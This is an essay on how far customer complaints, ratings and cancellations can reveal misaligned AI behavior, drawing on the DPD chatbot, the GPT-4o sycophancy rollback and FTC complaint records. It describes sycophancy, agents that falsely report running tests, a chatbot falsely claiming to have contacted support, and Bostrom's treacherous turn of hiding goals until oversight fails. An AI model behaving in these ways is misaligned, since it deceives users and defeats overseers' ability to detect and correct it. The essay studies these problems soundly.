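# Customer complaints and returns as a way to detect misaligned AI behavior

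## What counts as a complaint, a return and misaligned behavior

Customer feedback is one way a company can learn that its AI product is misbehaving. In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, was using the delivery firm DPD's support chatbot to trace a missing parcel. The chatbot could not help and failed to connect him with a person, so he started asking it for other things. *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that it wrote a poem about its own uselessness and then swore at his request, although it had told him that it was not allowed to. Beauchamp posted the exchange on X on January 18. One post drew 800,000 views in 24 hours, according to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*, and DPD switched off the part of the chatbot responsible, blaming an error after a system update.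 By the following Monday the chatbot seemed to be back online. DPD had acted quickly on Beauchamp's public complaint about the chatbot, but he still had no parcel when TechInformed covered the story.

### The forms of feedback

A complaint is a customer's statement to a vendor, a regulator or the public that a product did something wrong. A return means sending the product back for a refund; for software, the nearest equivalent is cancelling a subscription. Market feedback means all the signals that customers give a vendor.

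| Form | What it contains | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the vendor | The customer's own account, tied to an order or user account that the vendor can look up | Any trace outside the company |
| Complaint to a regulator | A description plus set fields. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle defects and recalls, asks for the vehicle's identification number, the part involved and any crash or injury | The vendor's internal logs |
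| Return | The product itself, often with a reason picked from a short list | An account of what happened |
| Cancellation | A date, sometimes a reason from a menu | Any link to a particular event |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating | One mark of approval or disapproval, attached to one answer | The reason, and anything the user finds out later |
| Public post | Whatever the customer chooses to show, often screenshots | The software version, and the parts of the exchange that the customer left out |

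The signals that take customers the least effort also carry the least information. A customer may cancel because the product lied or because the price went up. A thumbs-down at least points to a particular reply, which the vendor can read if it has kept the conversation, but users press the button before they have acted on the advice and seen how it turned out. Beauchamp's post was unusually detailed because a chatbot leaves a transcript that anyone can photograph, whereas owners mostly cannot read the records that a car or a vacuum cleaner keeps.

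### Misaligned behavior and its neighbors

Behavior is misaligned when an AI system pursues something other than what its users or developers intend. If the system attempts the task but fails because it lacks the ability, that failure is not misaligned behavior.

Researchers define misalignment in slightly different ways. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reserves the term for cases where the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. "Knowingly" here includes acting on an "instinctive" bias that the model has learned. If the system did not know it would cause harm, the paper calls the result a mistake. Its example is an agent running a power grid that burns out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. For customers, it matters more whose intent counts. The paper considers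 only the developer's intent, so its definition leaves out a product that does just what its maker wanted at the buyer's expense. The wider definition used here is closer to that of *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which describes misalignment as the pursuit of goals that differ from human intentions.

Three other things can look like misaligned behavior from outside: malfunction, misuse and hacking. In a malfunction, the system stops working as intended. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) treats misalignment as one kind of malfunction and calls the rest "pure malfunction", which is what "malfunction" will mean from here on. In misuse, the fault lies with a person who uses the product for a purpose it was not meant for. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 AI incidents, codes an incident as misuse if someone used the system to cause harm, even if the system worked exactly as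 designed. In hacking, an outsider breaks into the system or tricks it. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes this from ordinary misbehavior because a hostile person intended the result. One of its examples is prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a language model text that makes it bypass its own safety filters.

Four examples show where the boundary holds and where it gets hard to place.

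A user asks whether a business plan is sound, and the chatbot praises a plan that it would have criticized heavily if the user had asked for criticism. This is misaligned behavior because the chatbot was able to find the flaws. It is called sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. The best-known case is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which the company withdrew within days. Sycophancy is harder to classify when a company wants its chatbot to flatter because flattered users keep paying. If only the developer's intent counts, the flattery isn't misaligned. If the user's intent counts too, it is misaligned when the user wanted an honest answer, which some users don't.

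When a coding agent deletes files it was told to keep, the user sees the same result whatever the cause. Whether the deletion is a mistake, misaligned behavior or hacking depends on facts the user may never see. The instruction may have dropped out of the model's context window (the text it can take into account at once), which makes the deletion a mistake. If the instruction was still in the window and the agent deleted the files anyway because they kept a test from passing, that is misaligned behavior. An attacker may also have planted a command to delete the files in a web page that the agent read, which makes it hacking.

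A car brakes hard because its driver-assistance system mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. The system is still pursuing the goal its designers and driver want, avoiding a collision, so this is a malfunction, or a mistake in the sense of Shah and colleagues, rather than misaligned behavior. Complaints about unexpected braking are still useful evidence because they give a rough upper bound on how quickly complaints can expose less obvious faults. If owners' reports are slow to expose a fault that throws people against their seat belts, they are unlikely to expose a subtle one faster.

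An intruder hacks a robot vacuum and drives it around the living room. The intent is entirely human, and the vacuum's software may play no part beyond having let the intruder in. *Whose Risks Count?* would classify this as misuse by a third party. The owner sees the vacuum moving around at the wrong time of day, which a faulty timer could also cause.

Real events often fit more than one category, as Shah and colleagues say of their own scheme. DPD's chatbot is an example. DPD blamed an error, and an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism*, labels the event a malfunction. But the chatbot wrote fluent verse, and it swore as soon as a user asked, even though by its own account it had been instructed not to. That looks like mildly misaligned behavior. A strict coder could also call it misuse, because a parcel-tracking service isn't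 meant for writing abusive haiku, and Beauchamp's screenshots are compatible with all three readings.

### A complaint records a symptom

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) divides the existing schemes for classifying AI incidents into those that sort causes and those that sort harms. A customer can usually report the harm, such as lost money, missing files or a fright on the motorway, but doesn't have the access needed to find the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) places the agent's own error last in a sequence, after the design of the system and the context in which the agent worked, including the tools available to it. The right remedy depends on the cause. If malicious text on a website led the coding agent to delete files, cleaning the agent's inputs or blocking the site would help. Neither would help if the agent deletes whatever prevents a test from passing.

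One way to identify the cause is to ask what would have happened without it. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) used a language model to judge whether incidents in the news would still have occurred if the AI had been, say, practical rather than too imaginative. The paper uses "misalignment" to mean mismatched traits of that sort rather than misaligned goals, but the same test can be used for goals. For the deleted files, the question is whether they would have survived if the agent had been trying to follow its instructions. Answering it requires inspecting the logs or rerunning the session with one thing changed, which a vendor may be able to do but a customer with an empty folder cannot.

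Even good records may not show why an AI agent acted as it did. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) examines incidents from 2026 in which AI agents under training or evaluation reached real outside systems, and it separates the evidence that an agent acted from the evidence about why it acted. It draws on detailed disclosures by AI developers and a government institute. A complaint contains much less detail, and at best it establishes that the product did something.

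### The argument that the market will catch it

It does not follow that complaints are useless. A vendor need not know the cause at the outset, as long as unhappy customers give it a reason to go and look. Spelled out, the optimistic argument has five premises:

1. The misbehavior harms or annoys the customer.
2. The customer notices.
3. The customer attributes it to the product.
4. The customer reports it or leaves.
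5. The vendor then corrects the cause.

The economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University has defended the general idea for years. In his blog essay *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he expects many suppliers to compete and their systems to improve gradually, with problems "mostly dealt with as they appear". He imagines a taxi firm that uses an AI to schedule its cars. If the AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would quickly notice and replace it. The example relies on a broader claim that competition limits harm, just as a tenant's ability to move limits how much a landlord can exploit them.

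Hanson developed the point in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023). He argued that makers and customers together roughly choose the values implicit in an AI's actions, and that its typical behavior constantly reveals those values. In his view, makers and customers also suffer most of the harm when alignment goes wrong, so both have good reason to monitor and test. He expected companies to test in detail because they are liable for the damage and embarrassment their AIs cause, which fits what happened to DPD.

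Hanson relies on testing, law and liability as much as on customers to keep AI safe, and his essays here are mostly about catastrophe and loss of control. In a 2019 interview with the research group AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argued for waiting on the grounds that people will know more about the problem later and that working on it now takes effort away from other things. In *AI risk, again* (2023), he predicted that the shift to an AI-dominated economy would take roughly a decade, which he considered plenty of time for standard testing to reveal alignment issues.

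He also acknowledges weaknesses in the argument. In the Quillette essay, he wrote that competition sometimes leads firms to cheat customers "in ways they can't see", though he thinks this is rare. Where failures might hurt outsiders more than the firms responsible, he would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance. He grants that AIs, like people, might act deceptively when they can get away with it, and he wants to test for this. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, which discusses the economics of getting an agent to serve its employer, lists hidden information and hidden actions among the things that make the relationship harder to manage. These concessions bear on whether misbehavior hurts the customer and whether the customer notices.

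The bluntest commercial version of the argument is in the discussion under *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply to Hanson's 2023 post. A commenter there wrote that nearly every business tracks its revenue closely, so if customers grew unhappy and switched in large numbers, the firm would soon notice and investigate. Another commenter, who had written a lot of software, replied that companies find it extremely hard to trace a change in revenue to its cause, that switching is often costly, that there are few comparable suppliers, and that customers care about other things besides bugs. Companies catch faults in their payment and registration pages because they monitor those pages closely, but their monitoring elsewhere can be very patchy. The same commenter did not expect a misaligned superintelligence to reveal itself by behaving badly enough to reduce revenue before it had made its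 move. This last objection concerns scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, which closer attention to customers would not address.

Hanson's taxi firm is a favorable case because every premise holds. Stranded passengers are angry within minutes, there is one obvious culprit, and the firm that suffers can also replace the scheduler. Suppose instead that the scheduler picked routes two minutes longer than necessary because they improved some internal score. Passengers would lose time on every ride but have nothing to compare their travel times with, and the firm's revenue might not change.

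The last premise can fail even when the others hold. The University of Sydney (2026) discusses DPD's chatbot alongside Air Canada's, which gave a customer named Moffatt advice based on a policy that did not exist. The airline refused to honour the advice and, when Moffatt sued, argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument and Moffatt won, but a company that disowns its chatbot's statements has not started to investigate why the chatbot made them.

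The losses matter more when one counts harmful events than when one counts patterns. If each premise held four times in five, given that the ones before it had held, only about a third of harmful events would lead to a correction (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But a vendor can learn of a pattern without hearing about every event. Suppose that the reporting rate, the share of harmful events that lead to a report, is one in a thousand. If customers decide independently, 5,000 events will still produce at least one report with a probability of 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, which is more than 99 percent. In the DPD case, one customer was enough. Larger numbers do not help when the same obstacle keeps every customer from reporting. If no buyer can see the flaw, the reporting rate is zero however many units are sold. A low rate also delays detection, since reports arrive later and someone still has to connect them. The signal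 delay is the time from the first harmful event to the moment when someone able to correct the product recognizes the pattern.

The following sections test each of the five premises against what customers and vendors have done with chatbots, software agents, driver assistance and consumer robots.

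## What customers can and cannot notice

Customers complain about misbehavior only if they notice it and it hurts or annoys them. For half a century, economists have studied what customers notice, mostly with doctors, mechanics and taxi drivers in mind, and much of their work also applies to AI products.

### Search, experience and credence goods

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted products by when a buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can judge a search good by inspecting it before they pay, and an experience good by using it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it.

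Repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, also mention the taxi passenger in a strange city, who cannot tell whether the driver took the shortest route. Passengers would miss the taxi scheduler's two-minute detours for the same reason. The paper cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. It also cites a US Department of Transportation survey, which estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. The figures are old and come from other trades, but they suggest how much bad service can persist in a market when customers can't check it.

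After the work is done, the customer can usually see whether the problem has gone away. An expert can still cheat in three ways, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call undertreatment (doing too little), overtreatment (doing more than the customer needs) and overcharging (billing for work not done). A coding agent can do the equivalent of all three. If it does too little, the program still crashes and the user complains. If it rewrites a whole module to fix a one-line bug, the program works, and a user who is billed by the amount of text the model produces pays for the excess without knowing it. If it claims to have run tests that it skipped, the program may also work, at least for a while.

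Most AI products belong to all three of the economists' classes. Customers can compare prices and speeds before they subscribe. They learn by using the product whether the chatbot swears or the car brakes for shadows. They may never learn whether a legal answer was right or whether a summary left out an important paragraph. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) gives fabricated citations and code that fails only in rare cases as further examples. Users also differ in what they can check. A programmer can read a coding agent's changes line by line, but many people use coding agents because they can't program.

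Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022), in *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, tested whether people can judge an algorithm by working with it. In an online experiment, 1,263 participants did an estimation task with advice from an algorithm whose quality they could not verify. Explaining how the algorithm worked helped them recognize its bias, but their decisions got worse. Their decisions improved when the researchers revealed the correct answer after every round, which is feedback that users of real AI products rarely get.

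Wrong election information is an example of an error that users can't see. Before the US midterms of November 2026, the consultancy Dewey Digital tested seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI search summaries, for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. It asked them voters' questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9 percent of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9 percent of the answers, the error could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

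The companies disputed parts of this. According to the NPR story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the company's developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web version.

In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. A voter who relied on that answer would have discovered the mistake only if they tried to register after the real deadline. These errors look like simple mistakes rather than misaligned behavior, but a voter could not tell them from false dates given on purpose. The researchers found the errors by checking the answers against the facts, which people use chatbots to avoid doing themselves.

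Customers can't reward quality they can't see. Zhang and colleagues model two competing AI firms, each of which can sell either a reliable model or a cheaper, faster and less reliable one. The extra reliability is worth *v* to a user, but the slower speed reduces that value by *ℓ*. The reliable firm can buy an honest certificate, but only a fraction *λ* of users understand it. Before accounting for price, the average advantage users see in the reliable product is therefore *λv* − *ℓ*. If the reliability is worth $10 a month and the slower speed reduces that by $3, the true advantage is $7. But if only one user in five understands the certificate, the average perceived advantage is 0.2 × $10 − $3, or −$1.

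Under some of the model's conditions, both firms sell the unreliable version even though society would be better off if one of them sold the reliable one. This result follows from the model's assumptions, not from observations of a real market. The model also has only one round, so it leaves out reputation, from which users might learn over the years. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about using cancellations as a signal, because customers who cancel may be leaving the better product.

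### Four kinds of misbehavior

Customers may also notice the behavior and like it, or the behavior may hurt someone else. The table sorts misbehavior by its effect on the customer and lists the feedback a vendor should expect.

| Kind | Example | Feedback to expect |
|---|---|---|
| It annoys the user | A support chatbot swears at a customer | Complaints, low ratings and cancellations soon after the event |
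| It pleases the user | A chatbot praises a bad business plan | High ratings and more use, with complaints from the few who see through it |
| It harms someone else | A shopping agent invents a damaged parcel to get its user a refund | A satisfied user, and perhaps a complaint from the shop, which is not the AI vendor's customer |
| It is concealed | A coding agent claims to have run tests that it skipped | Normal ratings until someone finds out, by accident or by inspection |

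Hanson's stranded taxi passengers and DPD's abusive chatbot are in the top row, where the optimistic argument works about as well as he expects. Customer feedback mostly fails to reveal harm to outsiders and concealment. Misbehavior that pleases customers is a worse problem, because it raises ratings. A vendor that watches its ratings will think the product has improved, and if it trains its model on them, the model will misbehave more.

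One behavior can belong to several rows. A chatbot that takes its user's side in a family quarrel pleases the user and harms the relatives. If it also leaves out points it could have made in the relatives' favor, it is concealing information.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of misbehavior that pleases users, because the company published two accounts of it. After a model has learned from examples, OpenAI trains it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, safety and whether users like the answer among the signals.

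For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

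It isn't clear how new this use of ratings was. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on OpenAI's account, was surprised that the company seemed to be using the thumbs data this way for the first time, after collecting it for a couple of years. But OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as one of the signals the company uses to teach its models. Perhaps the ratings had played a smaller or less direct part before.

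Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. It also ran A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their behavior with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI launched the update based on the favorable test results, despite the vague unease among its own staff. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, called this decision the biggest miss of the affair.

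The rollout started on April 24 and finished on April 25, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, for the next two days, and by April 27 it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, to limit the damage. On April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

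Customers' ratings rewarded the behavior, and public complaints helped expose it. OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this", and researchers who later studied sycophancy describe a public backlash. But it is hard to say exactly how much the complaints contributed, because neither of OpenAI's accounts separates what it learned from public posts from what it learned from its own monitoring. The favorable A/B results are better documented, and they are a bigger problem for anyone who expects the market to catch such behavior, because customers' response to the product was one of the reasons OpenAI launched it.

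The same public can give different answers in A/B tests and in posts because the tests mostly report averages. An average rises when many people are slightly pleased, even if a few get terrible advice, but one of those few can write a post that thousands of people read. Posts also let people compare conversations. Praise that seems fair in one conversation looks ridiculous next to the same praise for somebody else's bad idea. OpenAI also used thumbs-up counts as one of the measures in its A/B tests, so it was partly checking the training against the same signal that had misdirected it.

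OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy, and let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when the A/B tests look good. Long-term satisfaction is also a flawed measure, because some users grow attached to a flattering model. Some later campaigned to get GPT-4o back.

### What the experiments found

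In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that human raters sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Researchers have since tested how strong this preference is and whether people recognize when they are being flattered.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed of them. It first measured how often 11 AI models took the user's side. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51 percent of these cases.

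They then ran two experiments on people. In one, 804 participants read an account of a quarrel of this sort, imagined they had written it, and then read an AI answer that either supported or criticized them. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot was GPT-4o, and the researchers told one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

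Participants in both experiments rated the quality of the sycophantic answers 9 percent higher and said they were 13 percent more likely to use the model again for similar questions. They also trusted it more, by 6 to 9 percent depending on the measure. In the live conversations, those who had talked to the flattering version judged themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to apologize or make amends. In their own descriptions of the chatbot, participants called it objective or fair about as often whether or not it had flattered them. Many of those it flattered believed they had got an honest opinion, so they weren't knowingly choosing flattery.

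One weakness of this design is that the alternative to flattery was a chatbot told to find fault, and people might prefer almost anything to that. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) offers a fairer comparison. In one of its studies, 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. So most people still preferred the sycophantic chatbot when a neutral one was available, although nearly half chose one of the other two.

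More flattery does not always win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants discussed opinions with four versions of a chatbot: objective, baseline, mildly sycophantic and strongly sycophantic. The baseline had the highest average scores for satisfaction (4.41) and trust (4.26). The objective version scored 3.76 and 3.73, and participants respected it significantly less than any other version. A vendor that made its chatbot more objective could expect lower ratings, and might reasonably conclude from them that the product had become worse. The baseline may itself have been sycophantic, since Cheng and colleagues found that leading commercial models endorsed users' actions about as often as a model they had deliberately made sycophantic.

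People can recognize sycophancy if someone asks them about it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) had people rate chatbots designed to be either high or low in sycophancy, and the ratings of the two groups differed by more than two standard deviations (*d* = 2.32), a very large difference. The scale's three parts relate to trust differently. People trusted chatbots less when they seemed obsequious (coefficients of about −0.3) and more when they seemed excited (about 0.25), while uncritical agreement made almost no difference.

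This helps explain the GPT-4o affair. Groveling puts people off, and they post about it. The harm comes from the chatbot agreeing with bad plans, which hardly reduces users' trust in it. A company that reacted only to complaints could remove the groveling, keep the agreement and see the complaints stop. Asking users in a short survey whether the chatbot ever disagreed with them might reveal more than millions of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

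Even people who discuss sycophancy are usually not alarmed by it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what users wrote about ChatGPT's sycophancy. Users expressed serious concern in about 9.5 percent of the discussions, for instance that the chatbot validated harmful thoughts. Others welcomed the behavior, and some defended it as a legitimate technique from psychotherapy, so a vendor reading the discussions would find conflicting feedback.

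*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) rated models on how much they agreed with and flattered users, and found no substantial trend toward greater sycophancy over time. Yet if customers reward flattery, competition should produce more of it, and Cheng and colleagues worry that it will. Customers' ratings alone would not have prevented an increase, so something else seems to be holding flattery back. It may be embarrassment of the kind OpenAI suffered, the tests that vendors now run, or the fact that obvious flattery stops working.

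### When someone else pays

Each quarrel in Cheng and colleagues' experiments involved another person who took no part in the conversation with the chatbot. When a chatbot persuades its user not to apologize, it also hurts the sister or flatmate who was waiting for the apology. The researchers also found that the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, so the user had less reason to suspect that anything was missing.

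Outsiders can complain too, but it is harder for them. The flatmate doesn't know that a chatbot was involved. A shop that pays out on a false refund claim sees a message from a customer and has no reason to connect it with an AI agent, let alone a particular version of one. Outsiders also have no subscription to cancel. Hanson would use liability law to fill this gap. The gap is narrower for physical products, because when a self-driving car cuts off another driver, that driver can at least see the car and its make.

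### A record of good behavior

An agent that skips tests and claims to have run them may have no plan beyond finishing the task with a good score. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a much more serious kind of concealment and argued that a long record of good behavior could falsely reassure people.

Suppose an AI system has goals its developers would reject, and it understands its own situation. It can work out that people will switch it off or retrain it if it reveals those goals while they still can. Its best course is to be helpful and cooperative while it is weak, and to drop the pretense only when people can no longer stop it. Bostrom called that moment the treacherous turn. Until then, the system would behave like one with good goals, so nobody could tell the two apart by watching their behavior.

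Suppose that one AI system in ten has dangerous goals. If the dangerous systems hid nothing, perhaps only one in a hundred of them would get through a year without a serious complaint, while all the safe ones would. A year without serious complaints would then cut the probability that a given system is dangerous from 10 percent to about 0.1 percent. But if the dangerous systems behave well on purpose, they all get through the year too, and the probability stays at 10 percent. In that case, customer satisfaction is no evidence that a system is safe, even when the customers are numerous and honest.

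The usual reply is that less capable systems will fail visibly first. To deceive everyone all the time, a system has to understand that people are watching, care enough about later outcomes to wait for them, and stay consistent across hundreds of millions of conversations with people who would enjoy catching it. It is unlikely to acquire all these abilities at once, so earlier systems should try to deceive people and do it badly, and people would learn from those failures. Hanson's expectation that AI will improve gradually among many competing suppliers supports this view. The GPT-4o update is modest evidence for it too, since its flattery was too obvious to last a week, and users have already posted exchanges in which AI systems appear to scheme.

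The reply is a good one while systems are still clumsy, but Bostrom partly anticipated it. In the history he imagines, early AI systems cause accidents, and driverless vehicles crash. Engineers then find that smarter systems have fewer accidents, and people come to believe that smarter AI is safer. That belief is true for years, but it becomes false when a system is clever enough to behave well for strategic reasons. Complaint figures would support the belief throughout, because complaints would fall as the products improved.

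Which side is right therefore depends on what people do with the early failures. If a vendor finds out why its agent lied about the tests and removes the cause, the failure has had the benefit promised in the reply. If the vendor only trains the agent until users stop objecting, the agent may become honest or it may become better at lying, and the complaints would stop either way. Wen and colleagues saw the second outcome on a small scale in 2024, when training on human approval made language models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right.

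## Which harms go unreported

Customers who notice that an AI product has misbehaved still have to report it, and people don't report most problems with the things they buy. In the 1970s, Arthur Best and Alan Andreasen surveyed about 2,400 urban American households about their purchases. The households had complained about roughly two in five of the problems they noticed, and had taken only about one in a hundred to a third party, such as a regulator or a consumer group.

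### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman explained much of this silence in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm's product gets worse, customers can leave (he called this "exit") or complain ("voice"). Complaining gives the firm more information than leaving does, but it takes more effort, since customers have to find someone to tell, explain the problem and perhaps argue about it. Few people will bother unless they expect it to work.

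Hirschman saw that customers may complain less when they can easily leave. Those who care most about quality, whose complaints the firm most needs to hear, tend to leave first. Their leaving may not hurt the firm, either. If several competitors share a fault, each loses unhappy customers to the others and gains some of theirs, so its revenue hardly changes. This counts against Hanson's argument that competition limits harm. If all the leading chatbots flatter their users, as Cheng and colleagues' tests suggest, someone who leaves one because of its flattery will probably switch to another with the same fault.

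Leaving a chatbot is easier than leaving most products. A free user can close the tab and never come back, and the vendor loses no subscription revenue. That user has no refund to claim, so they gain little by complaining. Complaining can also be embarrassing. Someone who spent weeks believing a chatbot's story about a murder plot would have to describe that belief to a stranger, and might have to attach the transcript.

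Many people also don't know where to complain. A mother in Utah told the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that ChatGPT was advising her delusional son not to take his medication. She hadn't told OpenAI because she couldn't find its phone number, according to her complaint in Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*. Another complaint, in the FTC's *Responsive Complaints* (2025), begins "This may not be the right place for this". Its writer had talked to ChatGPT after a son's funeral, and the chatbot had "confessed" to making a joke about sexually assaulting a child. The parent deleted the conversations and the app, then filed the complaint. Someone who had only deleted the app would have looked to OpenAI like any other user who had left.

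Unlike a household appliance, a chatbot can also stop a complaint from reaching the company by falsely telling the user that it has already reported the problem. A chronically ill user in Pennsylvania, whose complaint Gizmodo printed, had asked ChatGPT to compile and save many hours of writing. By this user's account, the chatbot said several times that it had alerted human support and was contacting them every hour, but later admitted that it had contacted nobody and saved nothing. Until then, the user thought that OpenAI already knew about the problem.

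People may also stop using a product because something much worse than dissatisfaction has happened to them. In their *Letter from Sens Schiff and Padilla to FTC Chairman Ferguson* (2025), two US senators urged the FTC to ask chatbot companies for data on heavy users, especially teenagers, whom the companies' systems had flagged for self-harm and who then abruptly stopped using the service. Some of those users may have died, but usage figures alone would look the same for users who had recovered, switched to another app or had a parent take the phone away.

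### What reached the FTC

In 2025, WIRED asked the FTC for all complaints that mentioned ChatGPT. It received 200, filed between January 2023 and August 2025, or six or seven a month. Most were about billing and service. B2B News' *ChatGPT accused of causing paranoia, delusions in users* (2025) reports that at least seven alleged ChatGPT had caused delusions, paranoia or spiritual crises.

Gizmodo's own records request covered about one year and produced 93 complaints about ChatGPT, many of which are probably also among WIRED's 200. Besides the mental health cases, the 93 included trouble cancelling subscriptions, scams on fake ChatGPT sites, and bad advice that left one person with a sick puppy and another with burning skin. The FTC had removed identifying details, so Gizmodo could not verify the complaints.

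*Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*, from the government technology news site FedScoop, gives a third count of complaints, about 200 against several AI companies, including xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. This count is easy to confuse with WIRED's because the totals are about the same. FedScoop couldn't verify the complaints either. Some of the people who complained had confused xAI with cryptocurrency services.

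Billing complaints understandably dominate, because a customer who has been charged three times knows the sum, has a bank statement and can expect a refund. A customer whose chatbot encouraged a delusion has none of these, and has to recover at least partly before blaming the chatbot. One of Gizmodo's complainants, in Florida, described an intense spiritual bond with ChatGPT that lasted until they "realized" the software had generated it all. Before that, they would have had no reason to complain. The Utah complaint came from the patient's mother rather than the patient.

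Some complaints would push a vendor in the wrong direction. FedScoop quotes users who were distressed that OpenAI had removed GPT-4o, a few months after the company withdrew an update that made the model flatter users. One reported shaking uncontrollably and being able to eat only soup. Their distress may have been real, but they wanted the model back. Hirschman expected loyal customers to stay and complain where others would leave, as these users did.

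A few complaints do describe what looks like misaligned behavior. One writer told the FTC that AI systems showed they knew their constraints while breaking them, and chose deception when being helpful conflicted with following the rules. This would interest a safety researcher much more than a disputed charge would. But the FTC doesn't respond to each complaint. It uses complaints to decide where to investigate and to warn consumers about fraud trends. Its spokesperson did not say whether it was using them to investigate any AI service.

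The FTC's figures also leave out people who complained only to OpenAI, just as NHTSA's complaint records leave out car owners who complained only to Tesla. A vendor may therefore know about far more complaints than the public does, and some vendors have reasons to keep those complaints private.

### How many people might have had something to report

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives only percentages. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), so the percentages imply roughly these numbers of people:

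| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Implied number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07 percent | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15 percent | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15 percent | 1.2 million |

These people showed signs of distress, but ChatGPT did not necessarily harm them. Many would have been ill anyway, and ChatGPT may have helped some by suggesting a crisis line. The rows can't be added up because some users appear in more than one.

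OpenAI also warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that it has to accept some false positives to catch enough of the real cases. Because these signs are so rare, even small errors can change the estimates a lot. If a detector wrongly flagged four in every 10,000 users, those users would make up more than half of the 0.07 percent in the first row.

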